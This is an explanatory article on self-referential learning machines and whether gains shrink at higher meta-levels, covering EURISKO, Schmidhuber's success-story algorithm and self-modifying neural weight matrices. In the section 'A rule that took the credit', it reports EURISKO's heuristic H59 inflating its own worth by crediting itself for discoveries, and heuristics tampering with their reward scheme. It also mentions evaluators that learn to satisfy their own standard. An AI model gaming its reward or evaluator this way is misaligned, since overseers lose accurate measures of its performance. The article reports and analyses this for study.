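# Self-referential learning machines and whether gains shrink at higher levels of learning to learn

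## What does it mean to add a level of learning?

A self-referential learning machine is a computer program that can change the procedure by which it learns, including the part of that procedure that makes the changes. Most machine-learning systems cannot do this. People write a learning procedure that adjusts the system's behaviour as data come in, but the procedure itself stays fixed. *Meta-learning*, or learning to learn, adds a second procedure to improve the first, and a third can be added to improve the second. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2020) recalls that in his 1987 diploma thesis he applied a method for evolving computer programs to itself, which gave a meta-level, a meta-meta-level and so on. Each higher level might bring a further speedup, or the benefit might be gone after the first or second.

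### A learner and its adjusters

Suppose a program forecasts tomorrow's temperature by multiplying today's readings by a set of numbers, called weights, and adding up the results. When the true temperature arrives, the program shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. This method is called gradient descent, and much of modern machine learning uses it. How far the weights shift depends on a number called the step size. The forecasting program is the *base learner*, the lowest level, which learns or solves the task itself.

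Training can fail if the step size is badly chosen. *Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the weights move too slowly to get far by the end of training if the step size is below 0.1, and jump about too noisily to settle if it is above 10. Somebody has to find the good range by trial and error, unless another procedure does it. Such a procedure might lengthen the steps while successive steps point the same way and shorten them when they start to point in opposite directions. A procedure that changes the base learner in this way is an *improver*, and it makes up level 1. How sharply it reacts is itself a setting, which another improver at level 2 can tune. Each layer of improvement is a *meta-level*, and a design that keeps separate improvers one above another has *stacked levels*.

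Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, describes the same arrangement as loops inside loops. The inner loop updates the model over many small steps, and the outer loop updates the inner loop's rule on a slower timescale. The loops don't have to take turns. Chandra and colleagues update the step size at every step, alongside the weights. This saves time, but when several things change at once, each level is tuning something that has already changed. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a moving-target problem and warns that the levels sometimes interfere until learning stops, so an extra level can do harm as well as help too little.

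The step-size example is a very modest case of learning to learn. Schmidhuber would not count it as "true metalearning", a term he reserves for systems that hold their learning algorithm as code and can rewrite that code in any computable way. An adjuster that can only make steps longer or shorter will never replace stepping with a better method. However, the bookkeeping is the same in both cases and easier to follow with a single number.

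### Why a stack has a fixed top

The improver at level 2 tunes the adjuster below it, but nothing tunes level 2, so a person has to choose its setting. A level 3 could tune level 2, but then a person would have to choose the setting for level 3. Any finite stack has a top improver with no other improver above it. In *Hyperagents*, a study of agents that edit their own code, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that adding a meta-meta system "merely shifts the issue upward" and leads to an infinite regress. The fixed top matters because everything below it can improve only in ways that the top procedure can propose.

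Kirsch asks whether meta-learning has gained us anything, given that people still have to design the procedure at the top. He answers that it can, because the top procedure may be simple and even wasteful, provided the learning algorithm it discovers works well on many other tasks. Adding levels never removes the need for a person to set the top one, but Chandra and colleagues found that, in the setup they studied, taller stacks of adjusters depend much less on the number chosen there. This is good for users but awkward for anyone hoping for large gains from high levels, since tuning a number that hardly affects the result brings little improvement.

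Self-reference is meant to end the regress by removing the stack of levels. In 1994 Schmidhuber proposed programs that "can modify the way they modify themselves", in which the learning algorithm is part of what it alters. In the temperature forecaster, one list could hold the weights, the step size and the sharpness of the adjuster's reactions. One procedure could alter any entry on the list, including those that govern how it makes alterations, so no setting would need a higher level to adjust it. Replacing the stack with one procedure that applies to itself is the *collapse of levels*, and a system built this way is a *self-referential learner*.

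Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, say that a self-referential neural network must be able to change all of its variables: its momentary activity, its weights, and anything that controls how the weights change. In a conventional network, a fixed algorithm updates the weights, so the network cannot change part of how it learns. Quite different systems also collapse the levels of learning into one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, identify this collapse in the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. In *Hyperagents*, the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies agents are part of one editable program.

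A system that rewrites itself needs some way to tell good rewrites from bad ones, and that part usually still stays fixed. Kirsch and Schmidhuber let a network make all of its own changes and gave more running time to the versions that scored better. They leave open whether that selection rule is itself a minimal improver at the top level. In the main experiments of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the agents could edit their method of improvement, but not the rule that chose which agents to build on or the tests that scored them.

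There is a case for deliberately preventing a learner from changing its own evaluator. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a checking procedure that approved changes to itself could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), uses a definition in which "better" always means better according to some evaluator. Self-reference is therefore a matter of degree. Here, a learner counts as self-referential if it can change its own improver, even when an outside test decides which changes are kept.

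### Rounds and levels

Gains can shrink from round to round or from level to level, and the two are easy to confuse. A *round* is one cycle of proposing changes, testing them and keeping the good ones, and any number of rounds can take place at a single level. The temperature forecaster might cut its average error by four degrees in the first round, two in the next and then one. Almost any learner that converges will show gains that shrink from round to round like this. Whether gains also shrink from level to level depends on how much an adjuster adds to the forecaster, compared with how much the adjuster's adjuster adds to that, and so on for higher levels.

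The gain from another round is different from the gain from another level. If a system with *n* levels scores *s*(*n*, *t*) after *t* rounds, the gain from round *t* is *s*(*n*, *t*) − *s*(*n*, *t* − 1), with the number of levels unchanged. If a system with *n* levels reaches performance *P*(*n*, *C*) at total cost *C*, the gain from level *n* is *P*(*n*, *C*) − *P*(*n* − 1, *C*), with the cost unchanged. Even careful measurements of the first gain can't determine the second, because they all come from systems with the same *n*.

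Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that most self-improvement loops built on language models level off quickly. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output, does so after a few iterations. But the way the model criticises and revises stays the same throughout, so the plateau shows only how much one fixed improver can achieve. The improver may have run out of useful proposals when a better one would still find some, or the base learner may already be doing as well as it can. The plateau looks the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires adding a level and running the system again. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang distinguish "weak" recursive self-improvement, which works within a fixed framework and inevitably meets diminishing returns, from a "strong" kind that improves the capacity to improve. They think no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

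A system's scores can keep rising even if its improver is not getting better. Zhou and colleagues note that later versions may do well because they have accumulated more experience or started from a stronger system.

In self-referential learners, the levels collapse and can't be counted separately, so researchers have to reconstruct the comparison between them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues run their system once with the improver editable and once with it frozen in its initial form. They also take an improver from a finished run, freeze it, and measure how much it can improve a task-solving agent within a set number of attempts. Zhou and colleagues ask for a stricter test that gives the old and revised improvers the same starting system, stored experience and budget, then compares their results. This is the closest such a design can come to measuring the gain from a level.

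### What counts as a gain

Adding a level of learning can help in several ways, and one benefit can come without the others. It can improve the final score on a fixed budget, let the system reach a given score sooner, or raise the best performance the system would reach with unlimited time. It can also spare people the work of tuning settings by hand.

Chandra and colleagues give a clear example of the last of these. Their learner got 77.48 per cent of the test cases right with its step size fixed at 0.01, and 88.35 per cent when an adjuster at level 1 changed the step size from that same starting value. The adjuster finished at 0.145. When the researchers ran the plain learner again with its step size fixed at 0.145, it got 88.81 per cent right. The adjuster was useful because it found a good setting without human help, but the learner did no better than it would have if a person had happened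 to choose that setting at the start.

Adding a level can speed up learning while lowering the final quality. Kirsch trained a neural network to act as a learning algorithm for simulated robots and compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm designed by people. The learned algorithm tended to need less experience to make progress, but it levelled off at a much lower score. The extra level therefore appears to help early in training and to hurt later. Kirsch expects broader training and larger models to narrow the gap, but for now, any claim about the gain from a level needs to specify which gain was measured and when.

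We also need to account for the computation that extra levels use, which is sometimes a great deal. Suppose that each change at level 1 takes 100 complete runs of the base learner, and each change at level 2 takes 100 changes at level 1. A single change at level 2 then takes 10,000 runs. If the two-level system performs better, the reason may be the added level or just the extra computation. Under the equal-cost rule, a fair comparison gives the simpler system the same total computation, to use for longer training or for trying out random step sizes, and counts only the remaining advantage as the gain from the added level.

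Not every level adds so much computation. In the tests by Chandra and colleagues, a simple adjuster left the reported running time at 16 milliseconds, while a more elaborate one raised it to 23 and scored slightly lower. If an improver takes months of computing to discover and then serves a thousand tasks, as in Kirsch's defence of the wasteful top procedure, it makes sense to spread that computing time over all thousand rather than count it all at once. The assumed number of tasks should then be stated.

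### Scores that cannot pass 100 per cent

The choice of scale alone can make gains shrink. If a base learner solves 80 per cent of a set of tasks, and level 1 raises this to 90, level 2 to 95 and level 3 to 97.5, the gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 points. Yet each level halves the number of failures, so the gains do not shrink when measured as the share of remaining failures removed. Because a percentage cannot exceed 100, a system that keeps improving must eventually make smaller gains in percentage points. Neither measure is correct in general, which is a good reason to choose one before looking at the results.

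The bottom of the scale can also distort measured gains. The starting agent in *Hyperagents* scored zero at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, because it failed to give its answers in the required format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. Easy fixes like this raise the score a lot at the start, while harder improvements near the top raise it only a little, so any slowdown looks larger than it is.

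This explanation may not fit every small gain. In a later experiment, the same researchers had agents grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Runs that began with agents already improved on other tasks ended at a score of 0.640, against 0.610 for runs that began from scratch. The researchers argue that modest gains still matter at scores this high, since going from 0.7 to 0.8 is typically harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1. That may be so, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it remains uncertain whether there was a real gain, even allowing for the ceiling at 1.0.

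### Two expectations

Some people expect self-improvement to compound. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), remarked that a machine able to surpass any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. On this view, each improver makes a better one, and progress speeds up. Others expect the gains to die out after one or two levels because the first adjuster does most of the good, the second adds a little, and anything higher takes more effort than it is worth. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues consider self-accelerating progress possible in principle and describe it as the long-term motivation for their work, but they say their results do not yet establish it.

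## How did the first programs rewrite their own learning methods?

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built one of the first programs that could work on its own methods of discovery. The program, EURISKO, grew out of an earlier one called AM, which had started with a few ideas about sets and arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. AM followed *heuristics*, rules of thumb about what to try next. One was to define a new concept whenever some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, and Lenat blamed its eventual standstill on this. In 1976, it seemed simple to fix this by having the program study heuristics the way it studied numbers. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that this proved much harder than he had expected and took six years to produce some successes.

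### Heuristics that edit heuristics

EURISKO stored its knowledge in *units*, records made up of named fields. Each heuristic had a unit, as did each weapon in a war game and the operation of joining two sets. A heuristic's unit held the conditions for applying it, the actions it carried out and a history of its use. Heuristics worked by examining and changing units, so one heuristic could change another as readily as it could change a mathematical concept. Lenat did not separate rules from rules about rules, which makes EURISKO an early example of the collapse of levels.

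Each unit had a *worth* between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell depending on how much computing time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies had come from it, and how often altered versions of it had proved fruitful. Weapons had a second worth for their usefulness in battle. Both worths started at 500 for the energy gun. Comparing it with other weapons produced nothing useful, so its worth as an object of study dropped to 400. Then, in simulated battles, ships with enough armour proved immune to energy guns, and its worth as a weapon fell to 100. When choosing which heuristics to run, EURISKO preferred those with higher worth, other things being equal.

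For example, EURISKO's heuristic H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic proposed making it more general. H12 began with a quick test of whether several conditions all held, and EURISKO changed the "and" between them to "or". The new version passed the test much more often but was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited changing "and" to "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited loosening the quick test at all. Most of these prohibitions were bound to be too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and kept records. The rule against changing "and" to "or" became permanent, as did a variant of the rule against loosening the test.

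The base learner looks for concepts, and level 1 edits the heuristics that guide the search. The surviving prohibitions changed how level 1 edited them, so this was learning at level 2. Lenat does not report whether the program found good heuristics any faster afterwards.

Lenat's account suggests how much more work each level takes. At one point EURISKO itself separated out the rules that could operate on other rules, and it kept the distinction because running them on rules usually took much longer than running them on ordinary concepts. Lenat explained in hindsight that testing a heuristic may mean creating and testing a dozen concepts, so it takes about ten times the effort of testing one concept. If the same ratio held one level higher, testing a rule for writing heuristics would take about a hundred times the effort of testing a concept.

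### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known success came in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which each entrant spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat gave EURISKO 146 units describing the game and a convential starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO then simulated battles between variants of this fleet. After a battle, it listed the differences between winner and loser, proposed design rules that would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. The variations were random at first, but the design rules that survived this check guided the next round.

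The resulting fleet had 96 ships, while most rivals had about twenty. Most of its ships were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons, but one tiny ship was so agile that hardly anything could hit it. The idea for that ship came by accident, when a lifeboat, the last ship of a beaten fleet, survived round after round. EURISKO's entry won the 1981 tournament. The organisers rewrote the rules to close the loopholes it had used, but a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982. According to LessWrong, the organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered again.

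The second victory is more informative because it shows that improvements to the heuristics carried over to a changed task. Many of the best design rules from 1981 had become illegal or useless, but most of the general ones still held. One was to choose a solution that was nearly extreme. EURISKO used it to quickly design a ship with practically no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet. How much time the improvements saved is unknown, because Lenat did not also run EURISKO without the old rules.

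The program also had Lenat's help. The runs took 1,300 hours of computing, and after every 12 hours or so he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and EURISKO with 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won without the other. He was no expert at the game, and told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played it by hand. But his edits were part of the process that improved the program, so we can't tell from the tournament results how much he contributed and how much came from the heuristics that wrote heuristics.

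### A rule that took the credit

Soon after EURISKO began writing heuristics, one of them, H59, reached a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat examined it and at first could not see why, but H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

It was difficult to stop EURISKO's heuristics from tampering with the way the program rewarded them, because they had access to all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat wrote. EURISKO had started with no fixed top level, but Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Decades later, Zhou, Yang and colleagues described the same danger of a checker learning to satisfy itself.

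Other attempts at deep self-modification also went badly. Lenat had stored the program's main control loop as units so that EURISKO could improve it, but its changes to the loop always caused bugs. It also tried to speed up its own code by replacing a slow test for equality with a faster, stricter one. Most of these replacements also introduced bugs, though occasionally one was an improvement. Another heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had written, and was itself one of the first to be eliminated.

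### Why the discoveries dried up

Lenat first thought AM stalled because it lacked new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Adding heuristics as a subject of study did not solve the problem, and this failure led him to a different explanation. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) develops that explanation and argues that the decisive factor is how a program represents what it knows.

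AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics, and made new concepts by altering these programs. Small changes to the code often made sense as mathematics. For example, AM could take the definition of a set whose members are all sets, replace "set" with "list", and get a list whose members are all lists. But as AM built on its own concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same small changes rarely produced anything useful.

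In Lenat's program EURISKO, each heuristic at first consisted of two blocks of code, an "if" and a "then", some of them longer than a page. Random changes to blocks of that size almost always produced useless or harmful rules. Lenat split the blocks into dozens of small, single-purpose fields, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The same operations then began to produce good heuristics. To keep the pieces small, EURISKO had to keep inventing fields, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

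Even so, EURISKO's results in mathematics were modest. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of field. One heuristic was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse operation, such as factoring, if the program would use it even once. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that people might have explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly to leave much for such a program to find, or that he might have organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

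If this account is right, a level can add little even when much better improvers exist. Level 2 needs a language in which small changes to an improver usually make sense. People had spent centuries developing such a language for mathematics but had none for heuristics. The poor early results at level 2 would then reflect the tools available there, and need not mean that the possible gains shrink with each level.

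Ken Haase, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO and found another weakness. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argues that a discovery program must be able to use its new concepts as raw material for further discoveries. A program that combines only the concepts it started with can produce a limited number of new ones, but if it can also combine the results, the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with each cycle.

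One of AM's most important rules failed this test. It turned lists into numbers by replacing every item in a list with the same symbol, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. But the rule recognised only a handful of ways to group lists, and the objects it produced had no internal structure for it to work on, so AM used it only once. Haase was building a successor, CYRANO, in which the corresponding rule produced complete concepts that the rule could process again.

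The two explanations are compatible, since objects without structure are also a poor representation, but both were constructed after the fact. Lenat admits that using his criteria for a suitable field to explain AM and EURISKO is circular, because he derived the criteria from his experience with those programs. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because, although it had behaved in new and interesting ways, nobody had run the follow-up studies that would show why it succeeded and failed. The programs were also limited by the need for people to type in new concepts and starting heuristics for every field, which, according to LessWrong, led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

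### The 1987 thesis

EURISKO and CYRANO were among the models for Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, because different situations need different strategies. He therefore wanted a learner to treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, and not to stop at the first meta-level. He thought the only way to do this was to apply some initial strategies to themselves, so that better ones could evolve.

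One of Schmidhuber's designs used genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, makes altered copies and new combinations of them, and gives the better performers more descendants. People normally write the procedures that alter and combine the programs. In his design, which he called meta-evolution, these procedures are also programs that evolve. Other programs alter them, and those programs evolve too.

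A program that alters other programs is hard to judge because it doesn't get a score on the task itself. We can judge it only by how well its products perform, and a program one level up only by how well the products of its products perform. Judging a program at one level therefore requires several results from the level below. In EURISKO, for example, testing one heuristic meant testing a dozen concepts.

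The thesis's other design led to *PSALMs* (prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms), which learn from payoffs. To illustrate the approach, Schmidhuber implemented a simple language that could refer to and extend itself, and put it under pressure to become organised. In his summary of the thesis, he names no other implementation and writes that the results do not show concrete cases of self-reference. He thought the approach would need much more powerful computers than existed at the time. He offered the thesis as inspiration rather than practical guidance, so its meta-levels are best read as a proposal, with no measured gain at any level.

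### Keeping only the changes that pay

Seven years later, Schmidhuber (1994) presented a working system in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*. EURISKO had relied on various worth ratings and its author's morning inspections to decide which changes to keep. Schmidhuber's system instead used one measure, the reward collected per unit of time. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) tested the general version, called the *success-story algorithm*, on mazes and arithmetic.

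The learner runs once and is never reset. It chooses its actions using a table of probabilities, called its *policy*, and some of those actions change the table. Before each change, the learner saves the old entries on a stack, a store that returns the most recent item first. The algorithm runs from time to time and puts checkpoints on the same stack. A checkpoint records the time and the total reward so far and marks the start of a new batch of self-changes.

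When the algorithm runs, it calculates the average reward per step since the latest checkpoint and compares this with the average since the checkpoint before it, or since the start of life if there is no earlier one. If the more recent average is higher, the latest changes stay and the algorithm adds a new checkpoint. Otherwise it restores the saved entries, removes the failed checkpoint and makes the same comparison one checkpoint further down. Write *R*(*t*) for the total reward up to time *t*, and *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₖ for the surviving checkpoints from oldest to newest. After each run of the algorithm,

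*R*(*t*)/*t* < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁)]/(*t* − *t*₁) < … < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₖ)]/(*t* − *t*ₖ).

Suppose a learner has collected 100 units of reward by step 1,000, including 60 since it changed itself at step 600 and 10 since it did so again at step 900. Its average reward per step is 100/1,000 = 0.10 over its whole life, 60/400 = 0.15 since the first change and 10/100 = 0.10 since the second. The algorithm undoes the second change because the average since then is lower than the average since the first, but it keeps the first because the average since then is higher than the whole-life average.

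The average of 0.15 includes the 10 units that arrived after the second change. A self-change is judged by everything that has happened since, including the effects of later self-changes. If a new change at step 1,000 brings in 50 units over the next 100 steps, the average since step 600 rises to 110/500 = 0.22. If reward instead stops altogether at step 1,000, the average since step 600 falls faster than the average for the whole life, and the two meet at 0.067 at step 1,500. Any check from then on undoes the change at step 600 as well.

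Schmidhuber and colleagues chose this measure because an early change may help mostly by making better changes possible later. The measure also counts the time the system spends learning, so it in effect includes the equal-cost rule. An elaborate learning method has to improve results enough to make up for the time it takes.

The algorithm can undo a self-change that helps only by making later changes better. For example, a learner might collect 0.10 units of reward per step and make a self-change at step 600 that leaves this rate alone but makes good changes more likely in future. If a check comes at step 900, the average since the change is still 0.10, no better than before, and the algorithm undoes it. If the learner instead makes a good change at step 900 and collects 40 units over the next 100 steps before the first check at step 1,000, the average since step 600 is 70/400 = 0.175. This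 beats the 0.13 for the whole life, so both changes survive. A change that improves how the learner changes itself must therefore lead to higher reward before the next check, or happen to coincide with a run of high reward.

Schmidhuber and colleagues recognise that the timing of checks can't be fixed well in advance, and they let the learner influence it. But when the intervals between checks are longer, a useless change made shortly before a good one shares the credit, because the learner has only one history to go on. H59 shared credit in much the same way, though here it happens by accident.

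The learner cannot change the algorithm itself, which Schmidhuber calls an unmodifiable top-level strategy in the 1994 version. The learner can change how it modifies itself, but it cannot rewrite the rule that compares the averages, so it cannot set its own worth to 999.

### Search in a maze

The first set of experiments used the algorithm to supervise an existing learning method, Levin search, which looks for a program that solves a problem by trying many candidates. It gives more running time to the more probable programs, and doubles the overall limit whenever it has tried them all without success. Without this supervision, Levin search took about 97 million search steps to find a four-instruction program that followed a shortest path of 127 steps through a maze with 952 open squares. Standard methods of learning from reward, given similarly limited information about their surroundings,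 did not solve the maze within a billion steps.

Schmidhuber and colleagues then made an *adaptive* version by adding an improver, which raised the probabilities of the instructions in each solution the search found, so that similar programs would come up sooner on the next problem. A third version added the success-story algorithm, which undid adjustments that did not lead to faster reward. The researchers tested all three versions in a smaller maze with seven goals, each further from the start than the last. The learner had to find the first four goals in each of ten rounds, then the first five, then six, then seven. In one condition the probabilities went back to their starting values whenever a goal was added, and in the other they carried over.

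The table shows how many search steps, in thousands, each version took to find all the goals in a set the first time it encountered that set.

| Method | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search alone | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, with resets | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| Adaptive with success-story algorithm, with resets | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
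| Adaptive, no resets | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive with success-story algorithm, no resets | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

On the easiest set, the improver made performance slightly worse because plain search already found those goals quickly. On the hardest set, with resets, it cut the work by a factor of 43, and the success-story algorithm then cut it by another factor of 1.6. Over all forty rounds, the algorithm reduced the total from 1.67 million steps to 1.05 million with resets, and from 1.82 million to 0.87 million without them.

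Undoing earlier adjustments helped most after the fifth goal. The improver had adjusted the probabilities so strongly towards the simplest solution for that goal that it was slow to find the sixth. As time passed without reward, the average reward since those adjustments fell, so the algorithm undid some of them. This made "jump" instructions, which the sixth goal required, likely again. In the runs with resets, only 61 adjustments were still in force at the end, compared with 377 when nothing undid them. Without resets, the figures were 63 and 996.

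The algorithm affected only which of the improver's probability adjustments lasted, not how the improver made them. It was therefore not a second improver in the full sense, and the factors of 43 and 1.6 are not quite the gains from two successive levels. The comparison also leaves out the work of choosing the improver's learning rate, which sets how strongly the improver reacts to each solution. The researchers tried 95 values and reported results for the best ones. The table does not show that, with the algorithm, the learner solved every task within 100 million steps at every learning rate. Without either the algorithm or resets, large learning rates failed on many goals. The algorithm thus made the choice of learning rate matter less, and Chandra and colleagues found a similar effect in their taller stacks.

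### A learner that edits its own editing

The second set of experiments was the first with full self-reference, and it gave the learner no ready-made learning method. The learner had a program of 50 cells, each with its own probabilities for seven possible contents. The contents could stand for instructions: add, subtract, multiply, copy, jump back to the start, raise a probability in the table, or end a batch of self-changes. At first all the probabilities were equal and the learner behaved at random. Eventually it raised a probability by chance, and the change stayed if reward came faster afterwards. Since the instruction for raising probabilities had its own probabilities, the learner could change how often and where it changed itself.

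In the 1997 arithmetic experiment, the learner could increase a probability only by a fixed 15 per cent, whereas the 1994 version had let it choose the size of each change. The 1997 learner also lacked the earlier version's instruction for reading its own probabilities. A richer language might have left more room for improvement at higher levels, but it would also have been harder to search.

The learner had to compute a series of functions from random inputs, starting with *x* + *y* and *x* + *y* − *z*, then the second, fourth and eighth powers of the latter. It received one unit of reward for an answer within 0.0001 of the correct one. The mix of tasks shifted gradually towards the harder functions as the learner's reward increased. After about 100 million trials, it computed the eighth power almost perfectly, with a program that subtracted twice, squared the result three times and returned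 to the start. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials for this function, a billion times as many.

But random search also lacks the learner's memory of earlier solutions and its practice on easier functions. A learner that changed only its arithmetic, using a fixed method, might have gained much of the same advantage. So we can't tell how much of the billionfold speedup, if any, came from the learner improving its own learning method.

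More direct evidence comes from how often the learner modified itself, which rose greatly soon after the start and fell again near the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues take this to mean that the system learned to do more learning while there was much to learn, and then to stop. They compare this to earlier evolutionary methods that adjusted their own mutation rates, and say the main novelty is that the system concentrated its changes on promising parts of the policy. They also say it is "quite difficult" to find out how far the system used self-modification to learn how to use self-modification, and that their graph of the frequency gives only a vague idea.

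The early rise is a change at level 2, since the learner altered how its own improver worked. The later fall could have a simpler cause. Each cell had seven possible contents, each with a probability of at least 0.001, so none could have a probability above 0.994. Most entries in the final program were at or near this limit. Any learner that settled on a successful arithmetic program would have made the self-changing instruction rare in this way, whether or not it had learned anything about learning.

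The learner made roughly 500,000 changes to itself, of which only about 200 were still in force at the end. The success-story algorithm discarded the rest. These totals do not show whether the learner's changes got better over time, because that depends on how the share of useful changes varied during the run.

The same method worked on a more complicated problem, in which two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. At first they reached it about once in 300,000 cycles of operation. In four simulations, the average trial length fell by a mean factor of 60 over 130,000 trials. Several versions of a standard method failed at this task. In another experiment, three agents chased one another, and all of them improved even though every catch for one was a loss for another.

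These results show that a self-modifying learner can solve problems that other methods of the time could not solve. They do not measure the gain from level 2, because the researchers report no run with the pattern of self-changes frozen at the start. Another weakness is that the success-story algorithm keeps changes because reward has risen so far, without any guarantee that they are the best available. Schmidhuber later addressed this by designing the Gödel machine, which requires a proof instead.

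## How can a neural network change the weights that do the changing?

A neural network's weights set how strongly one unit affects another, so they are in effect its program. A self-referential network needs a way to change all of them, including the weights that determine the changes. This is difficult partly because a layer has too few outputs to give each weight its own. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights but only 1,000 outputs.

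### An address for every weight

*A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (Schmidhuber, 1993) gives each connection a binary address, like a location in computer memory. Ten binary digits are enough for 1,024 connections, and twenty are enough for about a million. A small group of output units can therefore point to any weight in the network, including the weights that lead into those units.

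The network is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its own activity back into itself at each time step. Some of its inputs carry the error of its latest output. One group of outputs, the analysing units, gives the address of a weight to read, and the value of that weight arrives at a special input one step later. Another group, the modifying units, gives the address of a weight to change, and one further output, Δ, gives the size of the change. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ from unit *j* to unit *i* then follows the rule

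*w*ᵢⱼ(*t* + 1) = *w*ᵢⱼ(*t*) + Δ(*t*) · *g*(‖adr(*w*ᵢⱼ) − mod(*t*)‖²).

Here adr(*w*ᵢⱼ) is the weight's address and mod(*t*) is the address that the modifying units give at time *t*. The function *g* is close to 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so one weight changes by about Δ and the others stay the same.

In principle, such a network can run any weight-changing algorithm that fits within its memory and time, and can alter that algorithm while running it. But it starts with random weights, so it has no useful algorithm at first. Schmidhuber used gradient descent to find better starting weights. After each training sequence, his procedure calculates how every starting weight affected the total error, through all the changes the network made to itself. It then adjusts the starting weights and discards the weights the network ended with. He thought the rule of favouring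 algorithms that get better evaluations had to stay fixed, so the system can't be allowed to change it.

This training takes a lot of computation because the procedure has to track how each current weight depends on each starting weight. For *n* connections, that makes *n*² quantities, and the work at every time step grows as *n*² log *n*. A network with a million connections has a trillion of these quantities. Schmidhuber also expected gradient descent to get stuck often, at settings where every small adjustment makes the error worse although much better settings exist elsewhere. He ran no experiments, since he only wanted to show that such a network was possible.

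### A matrix that rewrites itself

Addresses let a network change one weight at a time. An *outer product* changes many at once by multiplying every number in one list by every number in another. Two lists of 1,000 numbers give a table of a million, enough to change every weight in the layer described above. Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that a network of connected variables can update all of them only by using some more than once, and the outer product is an efficient way to reuse them.

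The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers of 1991. Gradient descent trains a "slow" network to produce vectors whose outer products change the weights of a "fast" one. DeltaNet, a modern version, changes its fast weights at every step of a sequence, but its slow weights stay fixed after training. Researchers have also built systems in which another network changes the slow weights, but then that network's own weights are fixed. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) combines these levels into a single matrix.

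At time *t*, the matrix *W* receives an input *x* and goes through four steps:

(*y*ₜ, *k*ₜ, *q*ₜ, βₜ) = *W*ₜ₋₁ φ(*x*ₜ)

*v̄*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ φ(*k*ₜ)

*v*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ φ(*q*ₜ)

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ)(*v*ₜ − *v̄*ₜ) ⊗ φ(*k*ₜ)

The layer outputs *y*. The key *k* selects which part of the matrix's contents to change, and the query *q* selects the replacement. The matrix currently returns the old value *v̄* for the key and the new value *v* for the query. The function σ squeezes β to between 0 and 1 to give the learning rate. The softmax function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and ⊗ is the outer product. The update moves the matrix's result for the key from *v̄* towards *v*.

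One matrix produces all four results, so *v* and *v̄* each have one entry per row of that matrix. The update therefore changes the rows that produce the next key, query and learning rate, as well as the rows that produce the answer.

### One update by hand

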